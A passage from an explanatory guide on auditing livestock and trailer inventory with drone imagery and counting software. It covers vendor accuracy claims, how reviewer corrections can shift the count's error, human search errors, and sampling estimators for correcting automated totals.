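Vehicles are closer than sheep to what most auditors count, but the evidence on counting them is thin. A preprint from July 2026, not peer reviewed, proposes using drone counts to help detect companies that manipulate their reported profits. To show that the counting works, the researchers ran a small version of YOLOv8, which they had not trained on drone pictures, on two photographs of vehicle storage sites taken from a low-flying drone with a tilted camera. They counted the vehicles by eye to get the true numbers.

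The software counted 60 vehicles in a photograph that showed 55, and 6 in a photograph that showed 6. The preprint reports these counts as 90.9% and 100% accurate and gives their average, 95.5%, as its main result. This average weights the two photographs equally, although one showed 55 vehicles and the other only 6. Across both photographs, the software counted 66 vehicles instead of 61, which is 8.2% too many.

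These are net errors, so the five extra vehicles in the larger photograph could be five false counts, or twelve false counts and seven missed vehicles. The researchers used a confidence threshold of only 0.15, which may explain some of the overcount.

An overcount of this size could hide a serious shortfall. If the dealer's books list 1,200 trailers and 60 are missing, software that overcounts by 9.1%, as it did in the larger photograph, would count the remaining 1,140 as about 1,244. That is more than the books list, so the auditor might look for unrecorded trailers instead of missing ones.

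The rest of the preprint adds no evidence about counting. It defines a discrepancy score as the difference between the reported and the counted inventory, divided by the reported inventory, and relates it to accounting adjustments that leave room for managers' discretion. The companies in its financial data do not own the photographed vehicles, so the researchers simulated the scores. They state that the resulting strong relationship reflects the simulation and is not a finding. They call the 95.5% an existence proof, meaning it shows that good accuracy is possible but doesn't estimate how common it is. They left out pictures taken from directly overhead, on which they expect an untrained detector to do worse.

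### How accurate people are

Any accuracy figure depends on the count that the researchers took as correct, which often came from people. In *Use of Drones for Trough Reading, Animal Counting, and Production Monitoring*, Bastos, Barcelos and colleagues (2024) compared counts from drone pictures with counts by riders on horseback at another Brazilian feedlot, in pens of up to 150 animals each. The two methods agreed only fairly well, with a kappa of 0.250. Kappa is 0 when two sets of results agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 when they agree completely. For judging how much feed was left in the troughs, the kappa was 0.901.

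Some of the disagreement may come from the riders' mistakes, because the researchers treated the riders as correct and counted any mistake they made against the drone. People on the ground did make mistakes at this feedlot. A technician who had scored a water trough as intact changed the score to damaged after looking at the drone pictures. Kappa in its usual form also does not account for the size of a difference, so 149 against 150 is as much a disagreement as 100 against 150. The result is a reason to doubt that the two methods are interchangeable, but it does not give the percentage error of either.

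Experience seems to make a large difference to manual counts. *Counting sheep* compared people at four levels of experience with a YOLOv7 detector, using six flocks. People with 24 months of experience were 100% accurate, while the detector was much faster but only 85% accurate. The study attributes the detector's result partly to the number of training images and the limits of the hardware, so a detector with more training images and better hardware might be more accurate. Six flocks are too few to show that experienced counters never make mistakes. The result still gives little reason to trust a count by an auditor who counts sheep once a year, because the people who were 100% accurate were practised counters.

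Farmtender's *Ag Tech Sunday*, an article about a project to develop and sell an automated livestock counter, puts average human accuracy much lower, at 95%. It gives no method for the figure, and the people promoting the counter have an interest in a low one. The manual error in the 2018 trial was 0.15%, about a thirtieth of the 5% error implied here.

Whether the software improves on manual counting depends on which of these error rates is right. The 1.4% error that Pereira measured is much lower than 5% but about nine times as high as 0.15%. The 0.15% is the better guide to a well-run feedlot because it comes from an actual trial, though the cowboys' recounts may have lowered it. The error could well be higher at a crowded saleyard with untrained counters.

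To measure a count's accuracy, a trial can start with a known number. Scientific American reported that Jarrod Hodgson of the University of Adelaide and his colleagues did this for seabirds. They laid out ten replica colonies of decoy ducks, starting at about 500 birds, so they knew exactly how many each contained before testing drone and ground counts. An audit firm could do something similar by recording every trailer's serial number as it enters an empty yard, then flying the drone.

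### Figures from vendors and audit firms

Vendors often claim much better accuracy than independent trials have found. HeadCount, which counts feedlot cattle with drones and satellite technology, claims 99.997% accuracy, or three errors in 100,000 cattle. The figure appears in Drovers' *How Drones Are Revolutionizing Feedlot Inventory Management*, and DroneDJ attributes it to the company.

HeadCount's claimed error rate would be very difficult to verify. Testers would have to check about 100,000 cattle without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than claimed. They would also need a true count for comparison. Riders who miscount by 0.15% would be wrong about 150 of those animals, so a comparison with their count would mostly measure the riders' errors. Individual ear tags read at a gate would be a better standard, if no animals came or went between the reading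 and the flight.

DroneDJ also reports HeadCount's explanation that anyone can take a photograph and that the key is the quality control afterwards. The 99.997% figure therefore probably describes a count that somebody has already checked. That may be exactly what a feedlot wants, but an auditor cannot learn from it how often the software was wrong or how many of its errors the checking caught.

ZapCount, another livestock-counting company, claims separate accuracy figures of 97% for the software and 99.9% after human review, but cites no trial for either. If both figures are right, review reduces the error from 30 animals in 1,000 to one. These are large claims for both the software and the reviewer, and testing them would require the counts before and after review and a true number that the reviewer had not seen.

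Vendors' claims about time savings need similar care. ZapCount compares 8 to 12 hours of manual counting a week on a 1,000-head operation with a 20-minute flight, but the flight is only part of the work if someone then reviews the pictures. Gather AI's *Case Study* reports that the logistics company NFI used the vendor's drones to cut the time it spent counting warehouse inventory from 4,400 to 800 hours a year. The vendor calls this a 75% reduction, but its own hours give 82%, which suggests that nobody checked the headline figure against the data.

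The agricultural company PGG Wrightson launched Skycount in New Zealand in 2024 to provide counts that farmers need for audits and insurance. Wright (2024) reports that the service improves both speed and accuracy. An auditor who relies on such a service would need results for each site, with false counts and missed animals listed separately, rather than a single percentage on a website. The vendor should also disclose which pictures it discarded and whether a person corrected the counts.

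The claim that drones measure coal more accurately also comes from PwC itself. A proper test would weigh all the coal taken from a heap until it was gone, then subtract any new deliveries. A 1% error on the 400,000 tonnes at Aberthaw would be 4,000 tonnes, so the scales would need an error well below 1%.

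## How an auditor's corrections change a count

Human review normally reduces the number of errors in an automated count, but it can still move the total further from the true number. False counts and missed items offset each other, so a reviewer who removes most of the false counts but finds few of the missed items will lower the total. Research on how people search pictures suggests that this pattern is likely.

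### What a reviewer can change

Deleting a mark lowers the count by one. If the software saves only the final picture, there is no record of the deletion. Someone who opens the picture later sees a shadow with no box on it and can't tell whether the software never marked it or a person removed the box. Adding a mark raises the count by one and is easier to check, because the mark shows where to look for a trailer.

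Some edits leave the count unchanged, such as moving a box that sits half off its trailer. *Faster Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection in Indoor Scenes* (2018) notes that many annotation tools had no way to move a box. In such a tool, the reviewer deletes the box and draws a new one, which looks in a log like one false count and one missed item. An auditor who calculates the software's error rate from that log will overstate it.

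Redrawing the boundary of the counted area can add or remove dozens of marks. In aerial wildlife surveys, people still do most of this work by hand. According to *A unified three-branch deep learning framework for automated detection and counting*, they have to leave out animals beyond the edge of the counted strip and those already seen in an overlapping photograph. A later reader needs both the old and new boundaries to tell whether someone cut a row of trailers out of the counted yard or the row was never part of it.

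A reviewer can also reject a whole image, which leaves a gap in the count until someone flies over that area again or counts it on foot. The reviewer needs to record the reason, because the gap looks the same whether the image was blurred or its count looked wrong.

Overriding the total leaves less evidence to check than any other correction. If a reviewer changes the software's count from 99 to 100, the boxes marking the animals stay the same, so nobody can tell which animal the reviewer thought was missing, or whether they looked at the picture at all. Density-estimation software may allow no other kind of edit.

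Reviewers also need a way to record doubt. In *Drone images afford more detections of marine wildlife than real-time observers*, reviewers searched drone photographs for dugongs, a large sea mammal, and recorded how many sightings were certain, how many were uncertain and how many repeated an animal from the previous photograph. They also marked each sighting on the image so that an independent person could check it. They then dropped the uncertain sightings, which is reasonable in a survey that looks for trends. An auditor who dropped every doubtful trailer would count too few, and can usually settle the doubt by walking over to look.

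### A pen of 100 animals

Suppose a pen holds 100 animals and the software places 99 marks, 95 on animals and 4 on shadows, leaving 5 animals unmarked. The net error is 99 − 100 = −1 and the gross error is 4 + 5 = 9.

In one example, software counts 99 animals in an area that contains 100, because it misses 5 animals and counts 4 shadows as animals. A reviewer deletes all 4 shadows but finds only 2 of the missed animals, so the count becomes 99 − 4 + 2 = 97. Although every edit is correct, the net error goes from −1 to −3. The gross error, which adds missed animals and false detections, falls from 9 to 3.

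Suppose an automated count includes four shadows as animals and misses five real ones, and a reviewer removes all the shadows but finds only two of the missed animals. An auditor who wants to match each animal to an ear tag now has three errors to resolve instead of nine. But the review makes the total less accurate for an auditor who only compares it with the books, because it was one animal short and is now three short. The shadows had offset four of the missed animals, so the reviewer would have had to find four of the five to keep the net error the same.

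Let *a* be the share of false counts that the reviewer removes and *b* the share of missed items that they find. Then:

- remaining net error = (1 − a)FP − (1 − b)FN
- remaining gross error = (1 − a)FP + (1 − b)FN

In the pen, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, so the remaining net error is 0 − 0.6 × 5 = −3. If the software makes as many false counts as it misses items, the corrected total is too low whenever *a* is larger than *b*.

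This affects how the operator should set the software's confidence threshold. The next table uses the same yard of 1,200 trailers and the same three thresholds, but adds a reviewer who removes 80% of the false counts and finds 40% of the missed trailers. Both percentages are invented.

| Threshold | Count before review | Net error before | Gross error before | Count after review | Net error after | Gross error after |
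|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,260 | +60 | 80 | 1,208 | +8 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 0 | 60 | 1,188 | −12 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 1,115 | −85 | 95 | 1,147 | −53 | 55 |

The middle threshold gives the most accurate total before review, but the lowest is most accurate afterward because it leaves the reviewer mostly false counts to delete. The highest threshold leaves 90 missed trailers to find, and even after review the total is off by more than the 40 trailers the auditor can accept. An operator who knows that a person will check the marks should therefore choose a lower threshold than one who intends to use the raw count. The low threshold depends on a diligent reviewer. If they removed only a third of the false counts, the total would still be about 41 too high.

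*Iterative Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection* (2020) explains that precision and recall also show how many corrections a count needs, with one addition for each missed item and one removal for each false count. In a herd of 1,000 cattle, the count from the medium detector that O'Brien trained on feedlot pictures would need 68 additions and 40 removals. If a reviewer of such a count logs 40 removals but only 25 additions, they have probably overlooked about 43 cattle, assuming that the detector did as well at this feedlot as it did in testing.

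### When an edit is wrong

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they delete *D* real items and add *A* false counts, the net error becomes (1 − a)FP − (1 − b)FN + A − D, and the gross error rises by A + D.

If the reviewer of the pen also mistakes a black calf for a fifth shadow and deletes its mark, the count falls to 96. If they instead add a second mark to an animal, the count rises to 98, and this mistake brings the total closer to the true number.

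Wrong deletions matter more as the software gets better, because more of its marks are right. At the middle threshold, 1,170 marks in the yard are on trailers and 30 are not. A reviewer who deletes 80% of the false marks and 2% of the correct ones removes 24 false marks but also 23 trailers from the count.

In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors correction can introduce into KITTI, a public set of street photographs in which people had drawn boxes round pedestrians. They collected an average of about 48 answers per box as a reliable reference, then compared ways of correcting the original labels that took less work. The method that took the least work had 11 people per box say whether the object was a pedestrian, at about 3.4 seconds an answer. It introduced several hundred errors, and the researchers conclude that low-quality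 correction adds more errors than it removes.

The review of pedestrian labels in KITTI introduced fewer errors when it collected more answers and asked two separate questions: whether the object was a real human, and what the person was doing. The definition probably caused some of the errors, since KITTI does not count a seated person or a cyclist as a pedestrian. A yard has similar doubtful cases, such as a trailer with no wheels or one loaded on the back of another, and the reviewer needs a rule for these before starting.

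Penquitt and colleagues also saw many wrong additions. When they asked people to draw a box round anyone who did not yet have one, people frequently drew duplicates, often because they had not noticed the existing box.

### Why missed items are harder to find than false marks

A reviewer can catch a false count by checking whether each box holds an animal, but to catch a missed animal they have to search the rest of the picture, including the parts where there is nothing to find. Penquitt and colleagues say this is why missing labels are the hardest to detect. In about 1,500 KITTI photographs, they found 85 labels that were not on a pedestrian and, with their default settings, 228 pedestrians with no label.

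Several people checking the same images can still miss objects. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used sets of photographs. In three rounds, they showed people the points that others had already placed and asked them to add whatever was missing. Experts then checked a sample and found that 3.8% to 11.6% of the visible objects, depending on the set, still had no label.

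Many of the objects that people overlook are small. In one of the four sets, the original labels lacked 16,219 objects, but only 2,685 remained after the researchers excluded objects under 40 pixels high and those on which people disagreed too much. Objects should be easier to spot in a clear photograph of a yard than in one of a crowded street. The figures also give operators a reason to fly lower, since the extra pixels help the reviewer as much as the detector.

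Some vendors' claims look optimistic. ZapCount, a livestock-counting company, claims 97% accuracy for its software and 99.9% after human review. If most of the software's errors are missed animals, reviewers would have to find 29 of every 30 missed animals to reach 99.9%.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a target that was sometimes absent. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to Kunar (2022) in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches and found that searches for exceedingly rare items are highly prone to error.

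When counting software is good, a reviewer will search most pens and find no missed animals. For example, if the software misses one animal in 1,000 and each pen holds 100, the reviewer will find nothing in about nine pens out of ten.

Reviewers seem to miss items for two reasons. First, people stop looking too soon. Studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attribute more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss to incomplete searches, in which the radiologist never looked directly at the area. Second, people remember poorly where they have already looked (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024, *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*), so a reviewer may think they have covered a yard when they haven't.

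The other cause is that people want more evidence before they report something rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Training may reduce this reluctance. In earlier experiments that the paper describes, a short spell with many targets and immediate feedback made people readier to report targets in the long spell with few targets that followed. An audit firm could start each session with practice pictures that have many marks removed, though reviewers who are readier to add marks will probably also add more wrong ones.

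The effect on an auditor may be smaller than these experiments suggest. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, which an auditor seldom learns. Small studies also reported larger effects than big ones, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. The tasks also differ, since most participants looked for one target that might not be there, whereas a reviewer looks for an unmarked trailer among hundreds of marked ones.

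False marks can escape notice for similar reasons. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewing is almost as tedious as the original marking and that reviewers tend to agree with what is already there. Penquitt and colleagues tested this by asking people to name an object and giving only some of those people a suggested answer. People leaned towards the suggestion for kitchen objects, for example, but hardly or not at all for the street scenes in KITTI. Trailers are more like the street scenes, so a reviewer may well recognise most of the sheds, but only by looking at every box.

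Reviewers do not necessarily spend their effort where it is needed. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, had 120 people correct a detector's boxes on street photographs. People who saw plain boxes mostly adjusted those that already fitted well and left the uncertain ones alone. When colour showed how uncertain the edges of each box were, people turned to the uncertain boxes and finished about 7% faster. Average overlap with the reference boxes rose only slightly, from 88.3% to 89.0%. The experiment concerned the position of boxes, which hardly affects a count, and colouring boxes can't help reviewers find items the detector missed.

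Software can also show detections below the confidence threshold, in a different colour, so that some of the missed items get a box. Of 330 pedestrians in the KITTI photographs whom the original labels had omitted or boxed badly, one detector proposed boxes for 186 and another for 260, even when Penquitt and colleagues included the least confident detections. A reviewer who looked only at these suggestions would have missed 144 of the pedestrians with the first detector and 70 with the second.

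### Checking the marks or counting again

An auditor can avoid the software's influence by having someone recount the same picture without seeing the software's marks or total. Photographs make this practical. Brandon Depenbusch, who runs cattle feeding at the Kansas company Irsik & Doll, told Drovers that animals are easier to count in a still image because they aren't moving.

The seabird counts in *Precision wildlife monitoring using unmanned aerial vehicles* show what a careful recount involves. Seven to nine people counted each colony blind. They worked cell by cell through a grid laid over the picture, then went over it again at different magnifications until they were satisfied that they had counted every bird. This took each person 15 to 90 minutes per colony. Counters using a grid don't have to remember where they have looked, so it would also help someone checking marks.

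The recounter should mark each item as well as giving a total, so that the auditor can recheck every item that only the software or only the person found.

Comparing marks also gives a rough estimate of how many animals both the software and the person missed. Suppose the software correctly marks 95 of the animals in the pen of 100 and a person working alone correctly marks 90, with 86 animals marked by both. The software found 86 of the person's 90, or about 96%. If it found the same share of the whole pen, the pen holds about 99 animals, close to the true 100.

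The estimate depends on the software and the person making their mistakes independently, and often they won't. A calf under a feeder is hard for either to see. If they had missed mostly the same animals, and the overlap were 89 instead of 86, the estimate would fall to 96. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which 22 people looked for the letter T among Ls and saw every display twice. In displays with two clear Ts, people missed one of them both times in 4.8% of cases. When one of the two was faint, the figure was 17.8%. A second look at the same photograph will therefore do little to find the items that are hardest to see. A photograph from another angle, or a walk round the back of the workshop, would help more.

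*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment in which pairs missed significantly fewer rare targets than people working alone, and another in which dividing the kinds of target among several people also helped. By analogy, an audit team might ask one person to check the boxes and another to search the spaces between them.

The total also depends on how the team combines two people's marks. For *Efficient Endangered Deer Species Monitoring with UAV Aerial Imagery and Deep Learning* (2025), 4 scientists and 168 trained volunteers searched 39,798 photographs for marsh deer, and at least two observers checked each photograph independently. They found 231 deer, counting each animal once if any observer had recorded it. This method reduces missed items but keeps every observer's false counts unless someone resolves the disagreements. Cows, which can be mistaken for deer, appeared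 in 88 of the images.

An auditor who does a full recount loses the help of the software's marks, which can be considerable. In *Accuracy and efficiency of an artificial intelligence tool when counting breast mitoses*, 24 readers counted dividing cells in images of breast tumours, with and without software support. With the software, 21 of them found more of the cells, 13 made fewer false counts, and most were quicker. The study compared the readers' counts with and without the software, so it does not show whether their corrections improved the software's own count.

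A compromise is to search the picture before seeing the software's marks. Kunar tested this with 20 people untrained in reading mammograms. Under each method, they looked at 1,000 mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer. They missed 29% of the cancers when the marks appeared immediately and 21% when they had to search first, with no significant rise in false alarms.

The improvement is less convincing in detail, because it came from images in which the software had marked the wrong place. When the software had marked nothing, the order made no significant difference, and when its mark was correct, searching first was slightly worse, with 11% missed instead of 6%. People answered only yes or no, without pointing to the cancer, so some may have changed their answer to yes because of a wrong mark and been right by accident. They also spent only about half a second on the second look,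 so they were hardly searching again.

If the reviewer searches before seeing the software's marks, the auditor gets an independent recount that shows how many items the reviewer and the software each missed. This benefit doesn't depend on Kunar's result. Looking at the software's marks afterwards has to be compulsory, though. When Kunar let people choose whether to see the marks, they did so for only 34% of the mammograms and missed 32% of the cancers.

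### Stopping when the count matches the books

A reviewer who knows the ledger figure may stop correcting the count once the two match. In the pen of 100 animals, the running total falls from 99 to 95 as the reviewer deletes the shadows, then rises to 97 as they add two animals. If the ledger lists any number from 95 to 99, the count will match it at some point, and a reviewer who stops there will confirm a wrong figure. If the ledger lists 99, they would stop before making any edits.

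The same thing can happen to an auditor who makes only correct edits. Suppose the dealer's books list 1,200 trailers but only 1,140 are in the yard. The software makes 30 false counts and misses 30 trailers, so it also arrives at 1,140. The count is 60 below the books, more than the 40 the auditor can accept. Expecting 1,200, the auditor searches for missed trailers and finds 25. The count rises to 1,165, 35 below the books, and the auditor accepts the balance. The 25 additions were correct, but nobody looked for the 30 false counts, which remain in the total, and the dealer's books still overstate inventory by £600,000.

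Recounting only when two figures differ, as the cowboys sometimes did in the 2018 feedlot trial, also tends to correct errors that create a difference and miss errors that hide one. The risk is greater when the company's own staff make the corrections, because they know the books and may have to explain any shortfall.

The simplest protection is to withhold the ledger figure from the reviewer until the corrections are finished, and then save the corrected count. If it differs from the books, someone can review the pictures again, provided they look as hard for false counts as for missed items. The auditor can also decide in advance how much searching to do, such as two complete passes over a grid by different people, and do all of it even if the count matches the books after the first pass.

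## Estimating a whole inventory from a sample of recounts

Careful recounts are slow. Counting a seabird colony on a grid took up to 90 minutes, and a large feedlot may have 200 pens. An auditor can instead recount a random sample of the pictures, calculate the software's average error, and use it to correct the total for all the pictures. Survey statisticians have long used a few careful measurements to correct many quick ones. Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have developed their own versions of this method, mainly to save human labour.

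### Correcting the total

Suppose the software counts 20,000 cattle in photographs of 200 pens, one photograph per pen. The auditor picks 25 pens at random and has someone recount them without seeing the software's marks. On average, the recount is 0.8 animals higher than the software's count. If the auditor only replaced the software's counts in those 25 pens, the total would rise by 20 and the other 175 pens would stay uncorrected. The difference estimator applies the average to every pen:

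estimate = tool's total + N × mean of (recount − tool count)

N is the number of pictures, so the estimate is 20,000 + 200 × 0.8 = 20,160.

The formula uses only the net error in each picture, so false counts and missed items still offset each other. In a test from *A software pipeline for automated wildlife population sampling* (Marsh and Kurfess, 2023), software made nine errors on a herd of 31 cattle, but the net error was only +1.

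A different 25 pens would have given a different mean. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one random sample to another:

standard error = N × s ÷ √n × √(1 − n/N)

Here n is the number of pens recounted and s is the standard deviation of the differences, which is 2. The last factor adjusts for the eighth of the pens that the auditor has recounted, and would be zero if the auditor had recounted them all. The standard error is about 75 animals. For a 95% interval, the auditor multiplies it by 2.06 rather than the usual 1.96, because s is estimated from only 25 pens. The interval is 20,160 ± 154, or about 20,006 to 20,314.

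The company's ledger shows 20,400 cattle, so the estimated overstatement is 240. It would be 394 if the true count were at the lower end of the interval. If the tolerable misstatement is 300 animals, the best estimate is acceptable, but the auditor can't rule out an overstatement above 300. An auditor concerned only with overstatement could use a one-sided 95% limit, but that is still about 368. If further recounts gave the same mean and standard deviation, the auditor would need to recount about 94 pens in all to bring the two-sided limit on the overstatement from 394 to below 300.

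Even so, the software has saved a lot of work. Without it, the auditor would have to multiply the average recount by 200, and the uncertainty would depend on how much the pens differ. With a standard deviation of 15 animals between pens, 25 recounts would give an interval of about ±1,158 animals. To reach ±154, the auditor would have to recount about 176 of the 200 pens.

The software doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, as long as its errors are consistent. If it missed exactly ten animals in every pen, the differences would all be the same and a few recounts would correct the total. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) makes the general point that the difference estimator remains valid even if the prediction model is wrong, and that a good model only makes it more precise. The operator has to set the confidence threshold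 before anyone sees the recounts, or the differences may be smaller in the 25 recounted pens than in the other 175.

### When larger pens have larger errors

The ratio estimator multiplies the tool's total instead of adding to it:

estimate = tool's total × (sum of recounts ÷ sum of tool counts)

Both sums cover only the recounted pens. If the software counted 2,500 animals in the 25 pens and the recounts came to 2,520, the ratio is 1.008 and the estimate is again 20,160. The two methods give different answers when the sampled pens are unusually large or small. If the software had counted 2,750 animals in those pens and the recounts had come to 2,770, the ratio estimator would give 20,145 and the difference estimator would still give 20,160.

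Whether the ratio or the difference estimator is better depends on how the software goes wrong. Software that misses 5% of the animals everywhere is one short in a pen of 20 and nine short in a pen of 180. The ratio is the same in both pens, but the differences vary too much for the difference estimator to be precise. If the software instead marks one water trough as a cow in every pen, the difference is always −1 and the difference estimator does better. The same standard error formula works for the ratio estimator, with s as the standard deviation of (recount − ratio × tool count). The ratio estimator is slightly biased in small samples. An auditor should choose between the two before seeing the recounts, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever answer is closer to the ledger.

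### Recounting the doubtful pictures

Recounting the pictures in which the software was least confident finds more errors per hour, but the average error in those pictures does not represent the rest.

Suppose the software flags 40 of the 200 pens as low-confidence. It misses an average of four animals in each flagged pen, and its errors in the other 160 pens average zero. The correct adjustment is to add 40 × 4 = 160 animals. The table shows the average adjustment an auditor would estimate from 25 recounts, depending on how they chose the pens.

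| Choice of pens | Flagged pens recounted | Other pens recounted | Mean difference | Simple projection | Weighted projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 20 | 0.8 | +160 | +160 |
| Mostly flagged | 20 | 5 | 3.2 | +640 | +160 |
| Flagged only | 25 | 0 | 4.0 | +800 | Impossible |

If only the flagged pens are recounted, the simple projection gives 20,800 cattle. The ledger would then appear to understate the herd by 400, when it actually overstates it by 240.

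Weighting repairs the bias if every pen had some chance of selection. The auditor divides each difference by the probability that its pen would be chosen:

estimate = tool's total + sum of (recount − tool count) ÷ probability of selection

If the auditor recounts 20 of the 40 flagged pens, each flagged pen has a one in two probability of selection, so each one recounted represents two pens. The five pens recounted from the other 160 each had a 1 in 32 probability of selection and represent 32 pens each. The adjustment is 20 × 4 × 2 + 5 × 0 × 32 = 160. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces this kind of weighting to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. The weighting can't help an auditor who recounts only flagged pens, because the other 160 then have no chance of selection.

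The drawback is that a few pens can have a large effect on the estimate. If just one of the five unflagged pens had a difference of +3, it would add 96 animals. Ideally, the auditor would choose each picture with a probability proportional to the size of the software's likely error in it, but the auditor can only guess this from the confidence scores. According to *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), some probabilities can become so extreme that the estimate varies widely, so the paper blends the software-guided choice with a random one. The auditor also needs to save the probabilities, because nobody can reconstruct them later from the pictures. A method in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) calculates the standard error using only the probabilities of the sampled items.

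Errors that the software makes confidently are the most dangerous. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, estimated the rate of fraud among 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. Their model gave 39 of those frauds a probability of fraud below 1%. When the model guided which 2.5% of transactions they checked, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the method. With random selection, they did so 92% of the time. The researchers suspect that samples with none of the confidently misjudged frauds produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow.

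Something similar could happen at the feedlot. Suppose the software is exactly right in 198 pens but misses 80 animals in each of the other two because it drew the edge of the pen in the wrong place. A random sample of 25 pens would miss both of them about 77% of the time. The auditor would then find no differences, calculate a standard error of zero and accept a total that is 160 too low. Confidence scores might not reveal the problem, since the software may have given a high score to every animal it marked. Comparing each pen's count with the company's record for that pen would probably reveal both errors.

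### Savings from detector-guided sampling

Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, use the software's counts to decide which images a person should look at. They draw images with probability proportional to the count, so a picture with 200 marks is twice as likely to be chosen as one with 100. The estimate is then:

estimate = tool's total × mean of (recount ÷ tool count)

This resembles the ratio estimator, but it averages the ratios of single images instead of dividing one sum by another. It is unbiased because of how the images were drawn, provided the software's count is above zero for every image that contains items. In a feedlot where every pen holds about 100 animals, DISCount and the difference estimator would give nearly the same answer. DISCount helps most when a few images contain most of the items.

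The researchers tested DISCount on buildings damaged by the 2018 tsunami at Palu in Indonesia and on birds that appear on weather radar as they leave their roosts. The detectors' totals were off by 136% and 149%. To reach an average error of 20%, DISCount needed about a third as many images as random sampling without a detector.

Perez and colleagues report a larger saving in labour, ninefold for the birds and twelvefold for the buildings. Part of this saving comes from assuming that people check the detector's marks instead of drawing their own. They took the times from an earlier study of ordinary photographs, in which checking a box took 9 seconds and drawing one took 25.5. People who only check marks often overlook items the detector missed. An auditor who wants an independent recount can't rely on this part of the saving, which leaves a factor of about three. An average error of 20%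 is also far too large for the feedlot, where the tolerable misstatement is about 1.5% of the herd.

Images in which the software found nothing need separate treatment. Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every count so that these images can be drawn. Suppose the auditor adds one to each pen's count and the software has missed all 100 cattle in one pen. There is about a 0.1% chance that 25 draws include that pen, but if they did, it alone would add about 80,000 animals to the estimate. The method is right on average over all possible samples, but an auditor draws only one, and the estimate from a single sample can be far off. Looking at every apparently empty pen would be safer and usually quick.

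The intervals in the bird counts were too narrow. They were designed to contain the true number 95% of the time but did so in at most about 80% of cases. This is partly because a few very large ratios account for much of the uncertainty, and a small sample will often contain none of them.

A successor, *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025), retrains the detector on the images that people have already labelled and uses the new version to choose the next ones, without choosing any image twice. After people had labelled 50 of the 1,426 tiles in a photograph of a flock of swallows, the estimate was 11,977 birds, give or take 1,076, compared with a true count of 12,486. Across 11 radar stations, the average error was 23% after people had labelled 40 days of data and 6% after 200 days. With retraining alone, the detector's own totals were still off by 279% after 40 days.

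Hamilton and colleagues also tried the ordinary difference estimator, with a fixed detector and random recounts, and found it less accurate. But their detectors were poor and their birds bunched together, so the advantage would probably be much smaller in pens of similar size.

### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) approached the problem from machine learning. They wanted intervals that are valid whatever model made the predictions. To estimate an average, their method takes the mean prediction for all the data and adds the mean error in a labelled sample. Multiplied by the number of pictures, this is the difference estimator, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out, so the method offers little new to an auditor who wants a total. The newer work mostly extends the idea to other quantities, such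 as the relationship between two variables.

Bad predictions can make the plain method worse than ignoring the software. If the software's counts varied with a standard deviation of 20 but had nothing to do with the number of cattle, the differences would have a standard deviation of 25, against 15 for the recounts alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much the software counts for:

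estimate = λ × tool's total + N × mean of (recount − λ × tool count)

With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 the estimate ignores the software's counts. The method chooses λ from the data, and the paper claims that the resulting intervals always improve on those from labelled data alone. In practice that depends on having enough recounts, because the auditor has to estimate λ from the same 25 recounts used for the rest of the calculation.

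Later methods combine the correction with a guided choice of what to label. Wu and colleagues update both the predictions and the selection probabilities after every label, and compare each new label with a prediction made before they saw it. In an example using census data on income, labelling 10% of the people this way gave the same precision as labelling a random 16%. They tested the method on yes-or-no questions, not counts, and found that the extra complexity sometimes made the estimates less precise than those from simpler methods.

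The largest savings come from replacing human reviewers with a model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that estimates how often an online platform shows prohibited material. A language model labels the sample, and the system continually checks its labels against human-approved examples. Labelling was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than with human reviewers alone. In an inventory audit, a model would do the recounts, so one automated count would be used to correct another. General models still miscount crowded pictures, so auditors should not treat their counts as the true number.

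An auditor may also need separate totals for steers, heifers and calves, or for several sites. *Scalable Model-Assisted Multi-Target Estimation in Large Image Collections* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared estimation methods on five sets of images with 7 to 80 kinds of object. Detector-guided sampling did best with a moderate number of labels or few totals to estimate. Random sampling with a correction based on the model's predictions did better with very few labels or many totals, and a form of ratio estimator was competitive throughout. With only 25 recounts, a random sample and a simple correction are probably the best choice for most audits, and they are easier to explain to a client.

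### Projecting errors under the auditing standards

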